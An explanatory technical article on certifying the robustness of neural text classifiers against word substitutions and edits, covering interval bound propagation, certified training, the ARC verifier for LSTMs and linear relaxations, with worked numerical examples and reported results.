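# Certified robustness of neural text classifiers, and whether bounds from synthetic data hold for natural language

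## What is being proved when a text classifier is verified?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed number of classes. Spam filters are text classifiers, as are programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Most current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's weights, a large collection of numbers, until the network labels example texts correctly. A network trained this way can be accurate on ordinary text and still change its answer when a word is replaced with a near-synonym. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a film review that a network classed as negative. After an automated search replaced the word "found" with "discovered", the same network classed the review as positive.

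Certified robustness is an attempt to rule out such flips by proof. Here, a certificate is a proof that a given network assigns the same label to every text in a stated set around a given text. That set is called the perturbation set, and the program that looks for the proof is called a verifier. Usage varies between communities. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to be certifiable, uses "certificate" to mean the radius within which the label cannot change.

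Text classifiers are verified for robustness, which is a weaker property than correctness. A proof of correctness would need a mathematical definition of the right answer, and nobody has one for "this review is positive". Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that anyone who could write such a definition would probably not need a neural network. Robustness avoids the problem because it only compares the network's answers on neighbouring texts. However, it relies on the assumption that the edits in the perturbation set leave the true label unchanged. Whoever writes the set makes that assumption, and the verifier does not check it.

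### From words to class scores

Networks compute with numbers, so the first step replaces each word with a list of numbers called an embedding. Jia and colleagues start from 300-number embeddings taken from a public table called GloVe. Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. Albarghouthi (2021), in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that verification depends on this similarity, because if synonyms had arbitrary embeddings, a region containing all of them could be arbitrarily large.

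A text of n words is now a sequence of vectors x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. A recurrent neural network reads them in order and keeps a running summary, the hidden state h. In the simplest version each step is

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

and after the last word the network computes one score per class:

s = V hₙ + d.

The matrices W, U and V and the vectors b and d are the weights. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1, and h₀ is a fixed starting state, usually all zeros. A recurrent network uses the same W and U at every step, so applying it to a 20-word sentence amounts to running a 20-layer network with repeated weights. A change to the first word passes through all 20 layers before it reaches the scores.

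The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Many classifiers convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, but softmax keeps the order of the classes, so a verifier can skip it and work on the scores. If "positive" scores 2.1 and "negative" scores 0.4, softmax gives "positive" a probability of about 85 percent, but the predicted label is "positive" with or without it.

Simple recurrent networks tend to lose track of early words. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second running vector, the cell state c, and a set of gates that control what enters and leaves it:

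- Input gate: iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Uⁱhₜ₋₁ + bⁱ)
- Forget gate: fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Uᶠhₜ₋₁ + bᶠ)
- Candidate values: gₜ = tanh(Wᵍxₜ + Uᵍhₜ₋₁ + bᵍ)
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Uᵒhₜ₋₁ + bᵒ)
- Cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- Hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A forget gate near 1 keeps the old cell state almost unchanged, and one near 0 erases it. The last two lines make verification harder because each multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so a change to one word changes both factors at once. In *POPQORN*, one of the first verifiers for recurrent networks, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) identify this coupling as a difficulty that did not arise in earlier methods for feed-forward networks.

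### The property and the set it ranges over

Write S(x) for the perturbation set around a text x with correct label y. The margin of any text x′ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others:

m(x′) = s_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of s_k(x′).

The network is locally robust at x if

m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in S(x).

The property is called "local" because it concerns the surroundings of one text. It also requires the network to classify x itself correctly, since x belongs to its own perturbation set. Some definitions require only that the label stay the same, so a network can satisfy them while misclassifying x.

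Almost everything of interest then depends on S(x), and the literature uses three main kinds. The oldest comes from image recognition and allows any vector x′ₜ in a ball of radius ε around each embedding xₜ. Under the ℓ∞ distance, each of the embedding's 300 numbers can change independently by up to ε, while under the ℓ₂ distance, ε limits the straight-line distance. Ko and colleagues use such balls and can also hold every word fixed except one, which is closer to how people tamper with text. They report a certified radius, the largest ε for which their verifier succeeds, and find it by binary search, increasing ε after a success and decreasing it after a failure. It is less clear what the radius means for a reader, because very few of the infinitely many vectors in a ball are embeddings of actual words.

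Word substitution stays closer to language. Jia and colleagues allow each word up to eight substitutes, which are its nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings adjusted to push antonyms apart. They then use a language model to remove substitutes that make the surrounding passage much less likely. Every word may change at once, so the verifier must cover all combinations. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) still uses up to eight neighbours from the same kind of embeddings.

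Giving all synonyms the same embedding would make a classifier robust to synonym substitutions, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Any words linked by a chain of synonyms would have to share an embedding. Jia and colleagues found that this would collapse 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The third kind of set limits the number of edits. *CluCERT* (2025), a certification method for large language models, defines its certified radius as a whole number d such that changing at most d words never changes the label. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) combines a limit on the number of edits with a list of permitted ones. The attacker may replace a few words with synonyms, or a few characters with adjacent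 ones on the keyboard.

All three sets keep the length of the text fixed, but real attackers don't have to. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) also lists insertions, deletions, added sentences and paraphrases. A certificate for substitutions covers none of these.

### Why nobody tests every variant

The synonym set is finite, but it is often too large for a computer to run the classifier on every member. A 20-word sentence with 8 substitutes per word has 9 options at each position, which gives 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 quintillion. Checking them all at a million per second would take some 385,000 years. Film reviews are much longer. In IMDB, a standard collection of reviews, Jia and colleagues count a median of 10³¹ variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

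A tight limit on the number of edits makes it feasible to check every version of a sentence. With at most three substitutions, the same 20-word sentence has 596,001 versions. Huang and colleagues ran exhaustive checks of this sort on short film-review sentences. The largest number of variants for any one sentence was 206 with one typo, 21,116 with two and 1,436,026 with three. They could not complete the checks for four typos, or for more than two on longer news texts.

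The usual fallback is an attack, which searches for a harmful edit without trying every possibility. Jia and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 variants of a review, recombines the most damaging ones and repeats this for 40 rounds. Finding a variant that flips the label proves that the network is not robust on that review. Failing to find one is only weak evidence of robustness, because the search covers a few thousand variants out of perhaps 10³¹.

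### What a verifier's answer means

A verifier avoids checking variants one by one by bounding the scores of all of them at once. The simplest method carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network. Albarghouthi gives a small example of the last step. Suppose the limits show that class A scores between 0.1 and 0.2 on every variant and class B between 0.3 and 0.4. Then B always wins by at least 0.1, and the certificate is complete. If B's limits are instead 0.15 and 0.4, the ranges overlap and the guaranteed margin is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, so the verifier stops without a verdict. A may still never win, because the variant that brings A up to 0.2 may not be the one that brings B down to 0.15, or the limits may be wider than anything the network can produce.

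A verifier is sound if the network really is robust whenever the verifier reports that it is. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict and its negative verdicts are also correct. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses these definitions and notes that no conclusion follows when an incomplete method fails to verify a property. Exhaustive testing is sound and complete where it is feasible. Complete methods for large input regions also exist, but the problem they solve is NP-complete even for networks built from the simplest common activation function, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, and in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most verifiers for text are therefore sound and incomplete. A result of "not certified" from such a verifier can mean either that a harmful edit exists or that none does and the bounds were too loose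 to show it.

This affects how one should read the headline numbers. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly after the search for harmful edits. The quantity people want, the true robust accuracy, lies between them:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

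The order holds only if all three refer to the same network, the same texts and the same perturbation set. Jia and colleagues give both ends for LSTMs on 1,000 IMDB reviews, with the synonym set described above:

| How the LSTM was trained | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Extra training on random substitutions | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| Training on the verifier's own bounds | 63.0% | 64.7% |

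The zeros in the first two rows mean different things. The ordinary network is fragile, since the attack alone brings its accuracy below 7 percent. The second network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 33 percent, and neither method can narrow that range. The two figures are close only in the third row.

When the gap is wide, the upper figure can greatly overstate robustness, even though attacks test real sentences. Huang and colleagues trained a character-level network on adversarial examples, and it kept 74.9 percent accuracy against the attack. When they tried every combination of up to three typos, accuracy fell to 25.8 percent, because the attack had missed harmful typos in about half of the test sentences. A network trained on bounds scored 73.1 percent on both tests.

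The lower figure can also mislead, because it depends on the verifier as much as on the network. Maleki and Adibi (2026) show this on images of handwritten digits in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. Attacks showed that their network's true robust accuracy was at most 48 percent. A slow, precise verifier certified only 22 percent of the images, partly because it often failed to finish. Running a fast, crude verifier first and the slow one on the remaining images certified 36 percent for the same network. Comparing certified accuracies between two networks or datasets therefore also compares how well the verifier suits each one.

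### One network, one text, one set

A certificate applies to one set of weights, one input and one perturbation set. Retraining the network voids it, even if the new weights differ only slightly, and each new text needs its own proof. A certificate for one synonym list also covers any shorter list drawn from it, but adding a single word requires a new proof. The network in the proof also differs slightly from the network in use. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates hold for exact real-number arithmetic and not for a deployed network, which rounds its numbers at every step. Certified accuracy on a test set is a count of many separate proofs, and it is informative about future texts only to the extent that they resemble the test texts.

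Much of the work on recurrent networks uses synthetic sequences generated by a rule, because the rule determines the correct label of every sequence, including the altered ones. Researchers can also vary the length, the vocabulary or the distance between the words that determine the label while holding the rest constant.

Jia and colleagues built one such task to test whether an LSTM can be certified when it has to remember something. The label depends only on whether the first and last words of a sequence match, and the attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. Their LSTM reached 100 percent certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. Their IMDB network, also an LSTM trained on its bounds, reached 63.0 percent. The drop has no single obvious cause because the tasks differ in many ways. The synthetic sequences had at most ten words, while reviews can have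 hundreds, and in the synthetic task the attacker could change only words that were irrelevant to the label.

Newer verifiers raise the same difficulty. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) obtain tighter bounds than their baselines on small photographs and the pen strokes of handwritten digits, but they do not test on text. Because a certificate for one input does not carry over to another, the question of transfer must be whether certification rates, the ranking of methods or the trends found on artificial sequences also hold for text that people wrote for their own purposes.

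## How does interval arithmetic bound a text classifier's output?

Many certificates for text classifiers rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), a simple method that carries upper and lower bounds through the network. IBP is fast enough to run on whole test sets and inside a training loop, but its bounds can be far too wide. Their width depends heavily on how the network was trained.

### From a list of substitutes to a box

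The verifier starts with a list of permitted substitutes for each word. Jia and colleagues take the embeddings of the word and of all its substitutes, and record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate:

lᵢⱼ = min over w in S(i) of φ(w)ⱼ

uᵢⱼ = max over w in S(i) of φ(w)ⱼ

Here φ(w) is the embedding of word w, S(i) is the list of words permitted at position i, including the original word, and j indexes the embedding's coordinates. Together, the limits define a box that contains every permitted embedding.

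Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with "movie" at (0.2, 0.7), "film" at (0.3, 0.5) and "picture" at (0.6, 0.6). The box is then [0.2, 0.6] × [0.5, 0.7]. It also contains points that belong to no word, such as the corner (0.6, 0.5). The triangle with the three words at its corners fills less than half of the box.

### Rules for each operation

Each operation in the network has a rule that turns intervals for its inputs into an interval for its output. A rule is sound if the output interval contains every value the operation can produce from inputs within their intervals. If every rule is sound, the final intervals contain the scores of every text in the perturbation set.

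**Affine layers.** An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and adds a constant b. Its output is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. For a weight vector w, the output interval has

centre = w · (l + u)/2 + b

radius = |w| · (u − l)/2

where |w| is w with all its signs made positive. Take z = 2p − 3q + 1, where p and q are the two coordinates in the example above. The centre is 0 and the radius is 0.7, so z lies in [−0.7, 0.7]. The three actual words give −0.7, 0.1 and 0.4. The upper limit of 0.7 comes from the corner (0.6, 0.5), where there is no word.

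Activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU never decrease as their input grows, so the verifier finds the new limits by applying the function to the two old ones. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, turns [−0.7, 0.7] into [0, 0.7].

An LSTM multiplies its forget gate by the old cell state, and both factors have intervals. The smallest and largest products always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so the verifier computes the four endpoint products and keeps the smallest and the largest. If a forget gate lies in [0.5, 0.9] and a cell state in [−1, 2], the four products are −0.5, 1.0, −0.9 and 1.8, and the result is [−0.9, 1.8]. Xie and Alanwar store intervals as a centre and a radius and use a slightly looser rule, which is also sound and gives [−1.1, 1.8] for the same numbers.

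Finally, the verifier issues a certificate if the score intervals guarantee a positive margin.

The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds, while their genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

The order of the steps also matters. In the example, a verifier could compute z for each word first and then take the smallest and largest values. That would give [−0.7, 0.4], with no contribution from the empty corner. Jia and colleagues use this order by passing each GloVe embedding through one trained layer before they draw the box. When they left this layer out, or drew the box before it, the convolutional networks they trained (CNNs, which apply the same filters to every short window of words) could be certified on at most 52.2 percent of their development reviews,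 compared with 72.5 percent when the layer came before the box. This method works only until the network combines several words, because the number of combinations then becomes too large to check each one.

### Why the limits are too wide

A two-word text is enough to show the main weakness. Let each word have a single number as its embedding, and let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6]. A small recurrent network has two units that start at 0:

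aₜ = ReLU(aₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

bₜ = ReLU(bₜ₋₁ + 0.5xₜ)

After the second word, the margin is m = a₂ − b₂ − 0.3. All the numbers are positive, so ReLU changes nothing. This gives a₂ = x₁ + x₂, and b₂ is half of a₂, so the margin equals 0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.3. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the true margin lies between 0.1 and 0.3. It is always positive, so the network is robust.

IBP reaches a different result:

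| Quantity | True range | IBP range |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.6] |
| b₁ | [0.2, 0.3] | [0.2, 0.3] |
| a₂ | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| b₂ | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.6] |
| m = a₂ − b₂ − 0.3 | [0.1, 0.3] | [−0.1, 0.5] |

Every interval is exact until the last line, where IBP subtracts the largest b₂ from the smallest a₂ and gets 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it cannot certify the text. But these two values cannot occur together, because a₂ is 0.8 only when both words are at 0.4, and b₂ is 0.6 only when both are at 0.6. The two units always move together, which separate intervals do not capture. Linear relaxations bound each quantity by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves this dependence, and they would certify this text.

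Raising x₁ by one unit raises the margin by 1 through a and lowers it by 0.5 through b, for a net effect of 0.5. IBP ignores the signs and adds the two effects to get 1.5, three times the true effect. Around a text with both words at 0.5, the network is robust to any change smaller than 0.2 per word, but IBP can certify only changes below about 0.067.

Xie and Alanwar measured this ratio in small models they trained on IMDB reviews. The models included Mamba, a recent recurrent design whose state update is simpler than an LSTM's. After ordinary training, the ratio ranged from 508 to about 178,000. With ratios this large, IBP has almost no chance of certifying a realistic set of substitutes, and under synonym substitution it certified none of the reviews for the ordinarily trained models. After training on IBP's bounds, the ratio ranged from 1.65 to 2.01.

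IBP loses information at gates in the same way. Some recurrent networks update their state with a weighted average, (1 − s)h + sv, where the gate s sets how much of the old state h to replace with a new value v. If h and v are both 1, the average is 1 for any s. But for s in [0.2, 0.8], IBP bounds the two terms separately and gets [0.4, 1.6].

### A simplex for a limited number of edits

Boxes suit the perturbation set of Jia and colleagues, in which every word may change at once. If an attacker may change only three words in a twenty-word sentence, the boxes are larger than necessary, because they also cover texts in which all twenty words have changed.

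Huang and colleagues replace the boxes with a single region for the whole sentence. Let x be the vector formed by joining all the word embeddings, and let p₁, …, p_M be the vectors of all the sentences that differ from the original by one permitted substitution. For up to δ substitutions, the region has these corners:

x, and x + δ(pₘ − x) for m = 1, …, M.

The region, called a simplex, contains every point between the corners. A sentence with δ substitutions at different positions equals x plus δ shifts of the form pₘ − x. This sum is the average of δ corners, so it lies inside the region. Sentences with fewer substitutions also lie inside.

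The verifier bounds the first layer by running each of the M + 1 corners through it and keeping the smallest and largest value of each output. These values are valid bounds because an affine function reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, and a monotone activation preserves the order of values. Later layers use ordinary interval bound propagation (IBP).

The simplex gives a tighter bound than the box when few words can be edited and a first-layer unit reads many words. Suppose a unit adds up one number per word over a 20-word sentence, and any substitution can move one word's number by up to 0.1 in either direction. If at most three words can change, the total can move by at most 0.3. The simplex gives exactly this bound, while the boxes give 2.0 because they let all 20 words change at once. For a unit that reads only one word, the box gives the correct bound of 0.1, but the simplex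 still gives 0.3 because its corners lie three times as far out as any real substitute. The box is also better when every word may change.

The gain is also limited to the first layer. In Huang and colleagues' word-level network, each first-layer unit takes a window of five words as input. The intervals for different windows are independent, so the bounds in later layers allow for three edits in each window instead of three in the whole sentence.

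### Training on the worst-case bound

A change in training made interval bound propagation (IBP) useful. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found, in work on images, that the bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but that with a suitable loss and training schedule, the network's weights adapt until the bounds are tight.

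Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Certified training adds a second loss, which the program computes from the worst scores that the intervals allow: the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss

where κ is between 0 and 1. The interval rules consist of simple arithmetic, so the training program can calculate how each weight affects the limits and adjust it accordingly.

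In the two-unit example, lowering the second unit's weight of 0.5 to 0.4 would be enough for the verifier to certify the text, because IBP's lower limit for the margin would rise from −0.1 to 0.02. The true minimum would also rise, from 0.1 to 0.18, but most of the shortfall in IBP's limit came from IBP's own error. Certified training thus favours weights whose effects do not cancel. This restricts what the network can compute, which may partly explain why such networks are less accurate.

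The worst-case loss is hard to minimise from the start because an untrained network's intervals are very wide. Jia and colleagues therefore begin with a smaller box, in which each limit lies only a fraction ε of the way from the original word to the limit's position in the full box. Over 20 to 40 passes through the IMDB data, they raise ε from 0 to 1 and the weight κ from 0 to 0.8. Training then continues with both held at their final values.

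They also tested whether this gradual increase is necessary. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 1,000 development reviews. "Bag of words" is a network that averages the word embeddings and ignores their order.

| Schedule | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box and weight both raised gradually | 68.8 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Full box from the start | 46.6 | 67.6 | 43.7 |
| Full weight from the start | 69.8 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
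| Both full from the start | 66.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that growing the box slowly is important but growing the weight slowly is not. The last row complicates this, because the LSTM lost almost 19 points when it was trained on the full box while the weight was still growing, but only half a point when both were at full strength throughout. The schedule also differed between data sources. For the synthetic task in which an LSTM compares the first and last words of a sequence, they first had to train for 50 passes without any worst-case loss, because training otherwise got stuck. Anyone comparing certified accuracy on synthetic and natural text has to decide whether to tune the schedule separately for each.

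Certified training also lowers accuracy on unaltered text. Jia and colleagues' CNN fell from 89 to 81 percent on IMDB, and each pass through the data took two to four times as long. With certified training, it reached only 86 percent on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that IBP is still the basis of the best certified training methods for images. Newer methods soften the worst-case loss. SABR propagates a smaller box around a harmful input that an attack has found, while MTL-IBP mixes the worst-case loss with the loss on an attacked input. Each method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and researchers have usually published results for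 one setting per method. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned every method over the whole trade-off, recent progress looked much smaller than the original papers had suggested. The same caution applies to the text results below, most of which come from a single setting.

### What the first two text studies found

Both 2019 studies trained small networks, which are now mainly of historical interest. Their results still show how to read certified figures. Jia and colleagues are often quoted as reaching 75 percent on IMDB, compared with 8 percent for ordinary training and 35 percent for extra training on random substitutions. These are accuracies under attack, and they belong to the CNN. The certified figures are separate:

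| Network | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| CNN | Random substitutions | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| CNN | Worst-case bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Bag of words | Ordinary | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| Bag of words | Random substitutions | 3.5% | 34.6% |
| Bag of words | Worst-case bounds | 68.9% | 70.5% |

Results were similar on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the network must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. A bag-of-words network trained on the bounds had 72.7 percent certified accuracy and 75.0 percent accuracy under attack. The same design trained on random substitutions instead had 68.5 percent accuracy under attack but only 7.7 percent certified accuracy.

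The LSTM's certified accuracy on IMDB was 63.0 percent, lower than the CNN's. Jia and colleagues point out that bounds may loosen over an LSTM's long chain of calculations, an effect that grows with the length of the text. But the LSTM's accuracy under attack was only 64.7 percent, so loose bounds at test time can explain at most 1.7 points of the gap with the CNN. If looseness caused the rest, it did so during training, by leading to weights that classify less accurately.

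Huang and colleagues measured true robust accuracy with exhaustive checks. On AG News, a collection of news stories in four topics, true robust accuracy with up to two typos was 65.1 percent after ordinary training, 81.6 percent after training on attacked examples and 87.1 percent after certified training. On single sentences from film reviews with up to three synonym substitutions, certified training raised true robust accuracy by less, from 69.8 to 76.5 percent, and lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.8 to 81.7 percent.

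For that last network, IBP certified only 44.5 percent of the test sentences. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) quotes this figure in its own comparison. The network was robust on another 32 percent that IBP could not certify, so even training on the bounds does not always make them tight.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the embeddings were part of the problem, because standard embeddings can place synonyms far apart. They repeated the experiment with embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. IBP then certified considerably more sentences, with a gain of up to 33.2 percent for an ordinarily trained network and a single substitution. A synthetic vocabulary would have the same advantage from the start if its designer placed interchangeable symbols close together.

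### Insertions and deletions in LSTMs

Boxes and simplices both assume that the text keeps its length. If an attacker deletes the second word, every later word moves up one place, so a box around position five would have to cover both the old fifth word and the old sixth. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a method called ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification). It describes edits in a small language that the same three researchers presented in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). Each type of edit has a rule for where it applies, a rule for what it puts there, and a limit on how often it may occur. For example, a perturbation set might allow up to two deletions of stop words (common words such as "the" and "to") and up to two synonym substitutions.

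ARC relies on the fact that an LSTM reads from left to right. Two edited texts that begin with the same words produce the same state up to that point, so the verifier needs to compute it only once. It groups the states by how much of the original text the LSTM has dealt with and by which edits the attacker has used so far. Let H(i, j, S) be the set of all states the LSTM can be in after reading i words of an edited text, when those i words stand for the first j words of the original and the attacker has used exactly the edits counted in S. Then

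H(i, j, S) = { LSTM(xⱼ, h) : h in H(i−1, j−1, S) } ∪ ⋃ₖ { LSTM(z, h) : z in fₖ(xₐ…xⱼ), h in H(i−tₖ, j−sₖ, S−k) }

The part before ⋃ₖ covers texts in which word j is unchanged. The rest covers texts in which an edit of type k has just replaced the last sₖ original words, xₐ to xⱼ, with tₖ new ones. The function fₖ gives the permitted replacements, and S−k means S with one fewer edit of type k. The union runs over the edit types that apply at this position. LSTM(z, h) is the LSTM's state after it starts in state h and reads z. A deletion has sₖ = 1 and tₖ = 0, so it leaves the state unchanged. A duplication has sₖ = 1 and tₖ = 2.

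These sets would still grow exponentially if computed exactly. ARC therefore stores each set as a box and replaces the union of two sets with their join, the smallest box that contains both. The join of [1, 2] and [10, 12] is [1, 12], which includes values that no text produces.

A single unit that sums its inputs, aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + xₜ, shows how the bounds are tracked. The example text is "to the movie", whose words have embeddings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The attacker may delete one stop word and may replace "movie" with "film", whose embedding is 0.6.

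| Edits used so far | After "to" | After "the" | After "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| One deletion | 0 | [0.1, 0.2] | [0.6, 0.7] |
| One substitution | – | – | 0.9 |
| One of each | – | – | [0.7, 0.8] |

The interval [0.1, 0.2] covers both the text that has lost "the" and the text that has lost "to". Joining the intervals in the last column gives [0.6, 0.9], which is the exact range for the six possible texts. In an LSTM, joining usually gives an interval wider than the exact range. But the verifier counts edits until the end of the text, so it never combines more edits than the attacker may make. The number of LSTM steps is proportional to the length of the text, with a factor that is small when the edit limits are small.

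Zhang and colleagues also use these bounds for certified training. They tested LSTMs on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, with up to two edits of each type. They could check every variant, so the table shows both true robust accuracy and certified accuracy, in percent.

| Permitted edits | Ordinary training: certified | Ordinary training: true | ARC training: certified | ARC training: true |
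|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and synonyms | 4.6 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| Duplications and synonyms | 0.5 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 64.0 |
| Deletions and duplications | 1.2 | 65.2 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

In the first row, training with ARC raised certified accuracy by 68 points and true robust accuracy by 8. So most of the gain in certified accuracy came from tighter bounds, and only a small part from a more robust network. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 84.6 percent to between 80.2 and 82.6.

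The bounds loosen as the attacker is allowed more edits. Zhang and colleagues tested the LSTM they had trained against two duplications and two substitutions under other edit limits. With one edit of each type, certified accuracy was 3.6 points below the true value, and with three it was 12.4 points below. With five of each, some sentences had around 10¹⁰ variants, too many to check exhaustively, but ARC still certified 41.7 percent of the test set.

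On the same sentences, with up to three substitutions, the ARC-trained LSTM had 73.3 percent certified accuracy, against 44.5 percent for the earlier CNN of Huang and colleagues. Their true robust accuracy was almost equal, at 77.9 and 76.5 percent respectively. One likely reason for the gap in certified accuracy is that ARC enforces the edit limit over the whole sentence, but the networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

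On IMDB, Zhang and colleagues allowed only one or two synonym substitutions per review. They compared ARC with the training method of Jia and colleagues and with ASCC, which trains a network on harmful points it finds between the embeddings of a word's substitutes. All figures are percentages, and ARC computed the certificates.

| Training method | Substitutions | Accuracy | Certified | True robust |
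|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1 | 87.7 | 77.8 | 82.6 |
| ARC | 2 | 86.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 |
| Jia and colleagues | 1 | 76.8 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| Jia and colleagues | 2 | 76.8 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
| ASCC | 1 | 82.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 |
| ASCC | 2 | 82.8 | 0.0 | 80.8 |

ARC has an advantage over the method of Jia and colleagues partly because their method prepares a network for any number of substitutions, while ARC prepared for exactly the number in the test. With two substitutions, ASCC produced the most robust of the three networks, but ARC could not certify it on any review, so ranking the methods by certified accuracy would put ASCC last.

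Which verifier certifies more inputs can also depend on how the model was trained. On 100 sentences from SST-2, Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with POPQORN, a verifier for recurrent networks by Ko and colleagues. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, and ARC took 0.17 seconds. On an ordinarily trained LSTM, POPQORN certified 28 percent of the sentences and ARC certified 5 percent. On an LSTM trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22 percent and ARC certified 67 percent. POPQORN crashed on 45 percent of the sentences there, which explains some of the reversal but perhaps not all of it. Xie and Alanwar saw a similar effect without crashes. On models trained with IBP, plain IBP certified 38.5 to 59 percent of IMDB reviews, while CROWN-IBP, which adds a linear relaxation, certified 9 to 48 percent. They note that their version of CROWN-IBP used looser boxes in the middle of the network than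 their plain IBP.

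## How are tighter bounds computed for recurrent networks?

Linear relaxations preserve the dependence between quantities, which interval bound propagation loses. For the two-unit network in the previous section, they recover the true lower limit of 0.1, where intervals gave −0.1. They take more computation than intervals, and the products in an LSTM make them harder to construct.

### Working backwards from the margin

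The standard derivation comes from POPQORN, the verifier by Ko and colleagues, and Lin and Hong build on it. It applies to the unrolled network, in which each time step is a separate layer. For a text of two words, the network is

y₁ = W x₁ + U h₀ + b,  h₁ = tanh(y₁)

y₂ = W x₂ + U h₁ + b,  h₂ = tanh(y₂)

m = v · h₂ + e

Here m is the margin over one rival class. The vector v is the correct class's output weights minus the rival's, and e is the difference between their constants.

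The verifier first needs an interval [l, u] for each entry of y₁ and y₂. The interval for y₁ follows directly from the ball around the first word. For y₂, the verifier treats y₂ as the output of a shorter network and applies the method below to it. It then encloses tanh between two straight lines on each interval:

α⁻y + β⁻ ≤ tanh(y) ≤ α⁺y + β⁺  for l ≤ y ≤ u

Where y is positive, the curve bends downwards, so the line through its two endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where y is negative, the curve bends upwards, so the line through the endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it. On an interval that contains zero, the curve bends both ways, and the two lines usually have to be further apart.

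To find a lower limit on m, the verifier replaces each entry of h₂ with one of its two lines. The sign of the coefficient decides which. If vᵣ is positive, a small value of unit r makes the margin small, so the verifier uses the lower line. If vᵣ is negative, a large value does the damage, and the verifier uses the upper line. Write a₂ for the coefficients multiplied by the chosen slopes, and k₂ for the sum of the coefficients multiplied by the chosen intercepts. Then

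m ≥ a₂ · y₂ + k₂ + e = a₂W x₂ + a₂U h₁ + a₂ · b + k₂ + e

The margin now depends on h₁ with the coefficients a₂U. The verifier repeats the step with these in place of v, choosing lines by their signs, and gets a₁ and k₁. What remains is linear in the two words:

m ≥ a₁W x₁ + a₂W x₂ + K

where K = a₁U h₀ + (a₁ + a₂) · b + k₁ + k₂ + e.

Finally, the verifier minimises this expression over the perturbation set. Suppose each word vector may move by up to ε from its original position x̄ₜ under the ℓₚ distance. Hölder's inequality gives the largest drop that a linear function can suffer, and the lower limit is

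m ≥ a₁W x̄₁ + a₂W x̄₂ + K − ε(‖a₁W‖_q + ‖a₂W‖_q),  with 1/p + 1/q = 1

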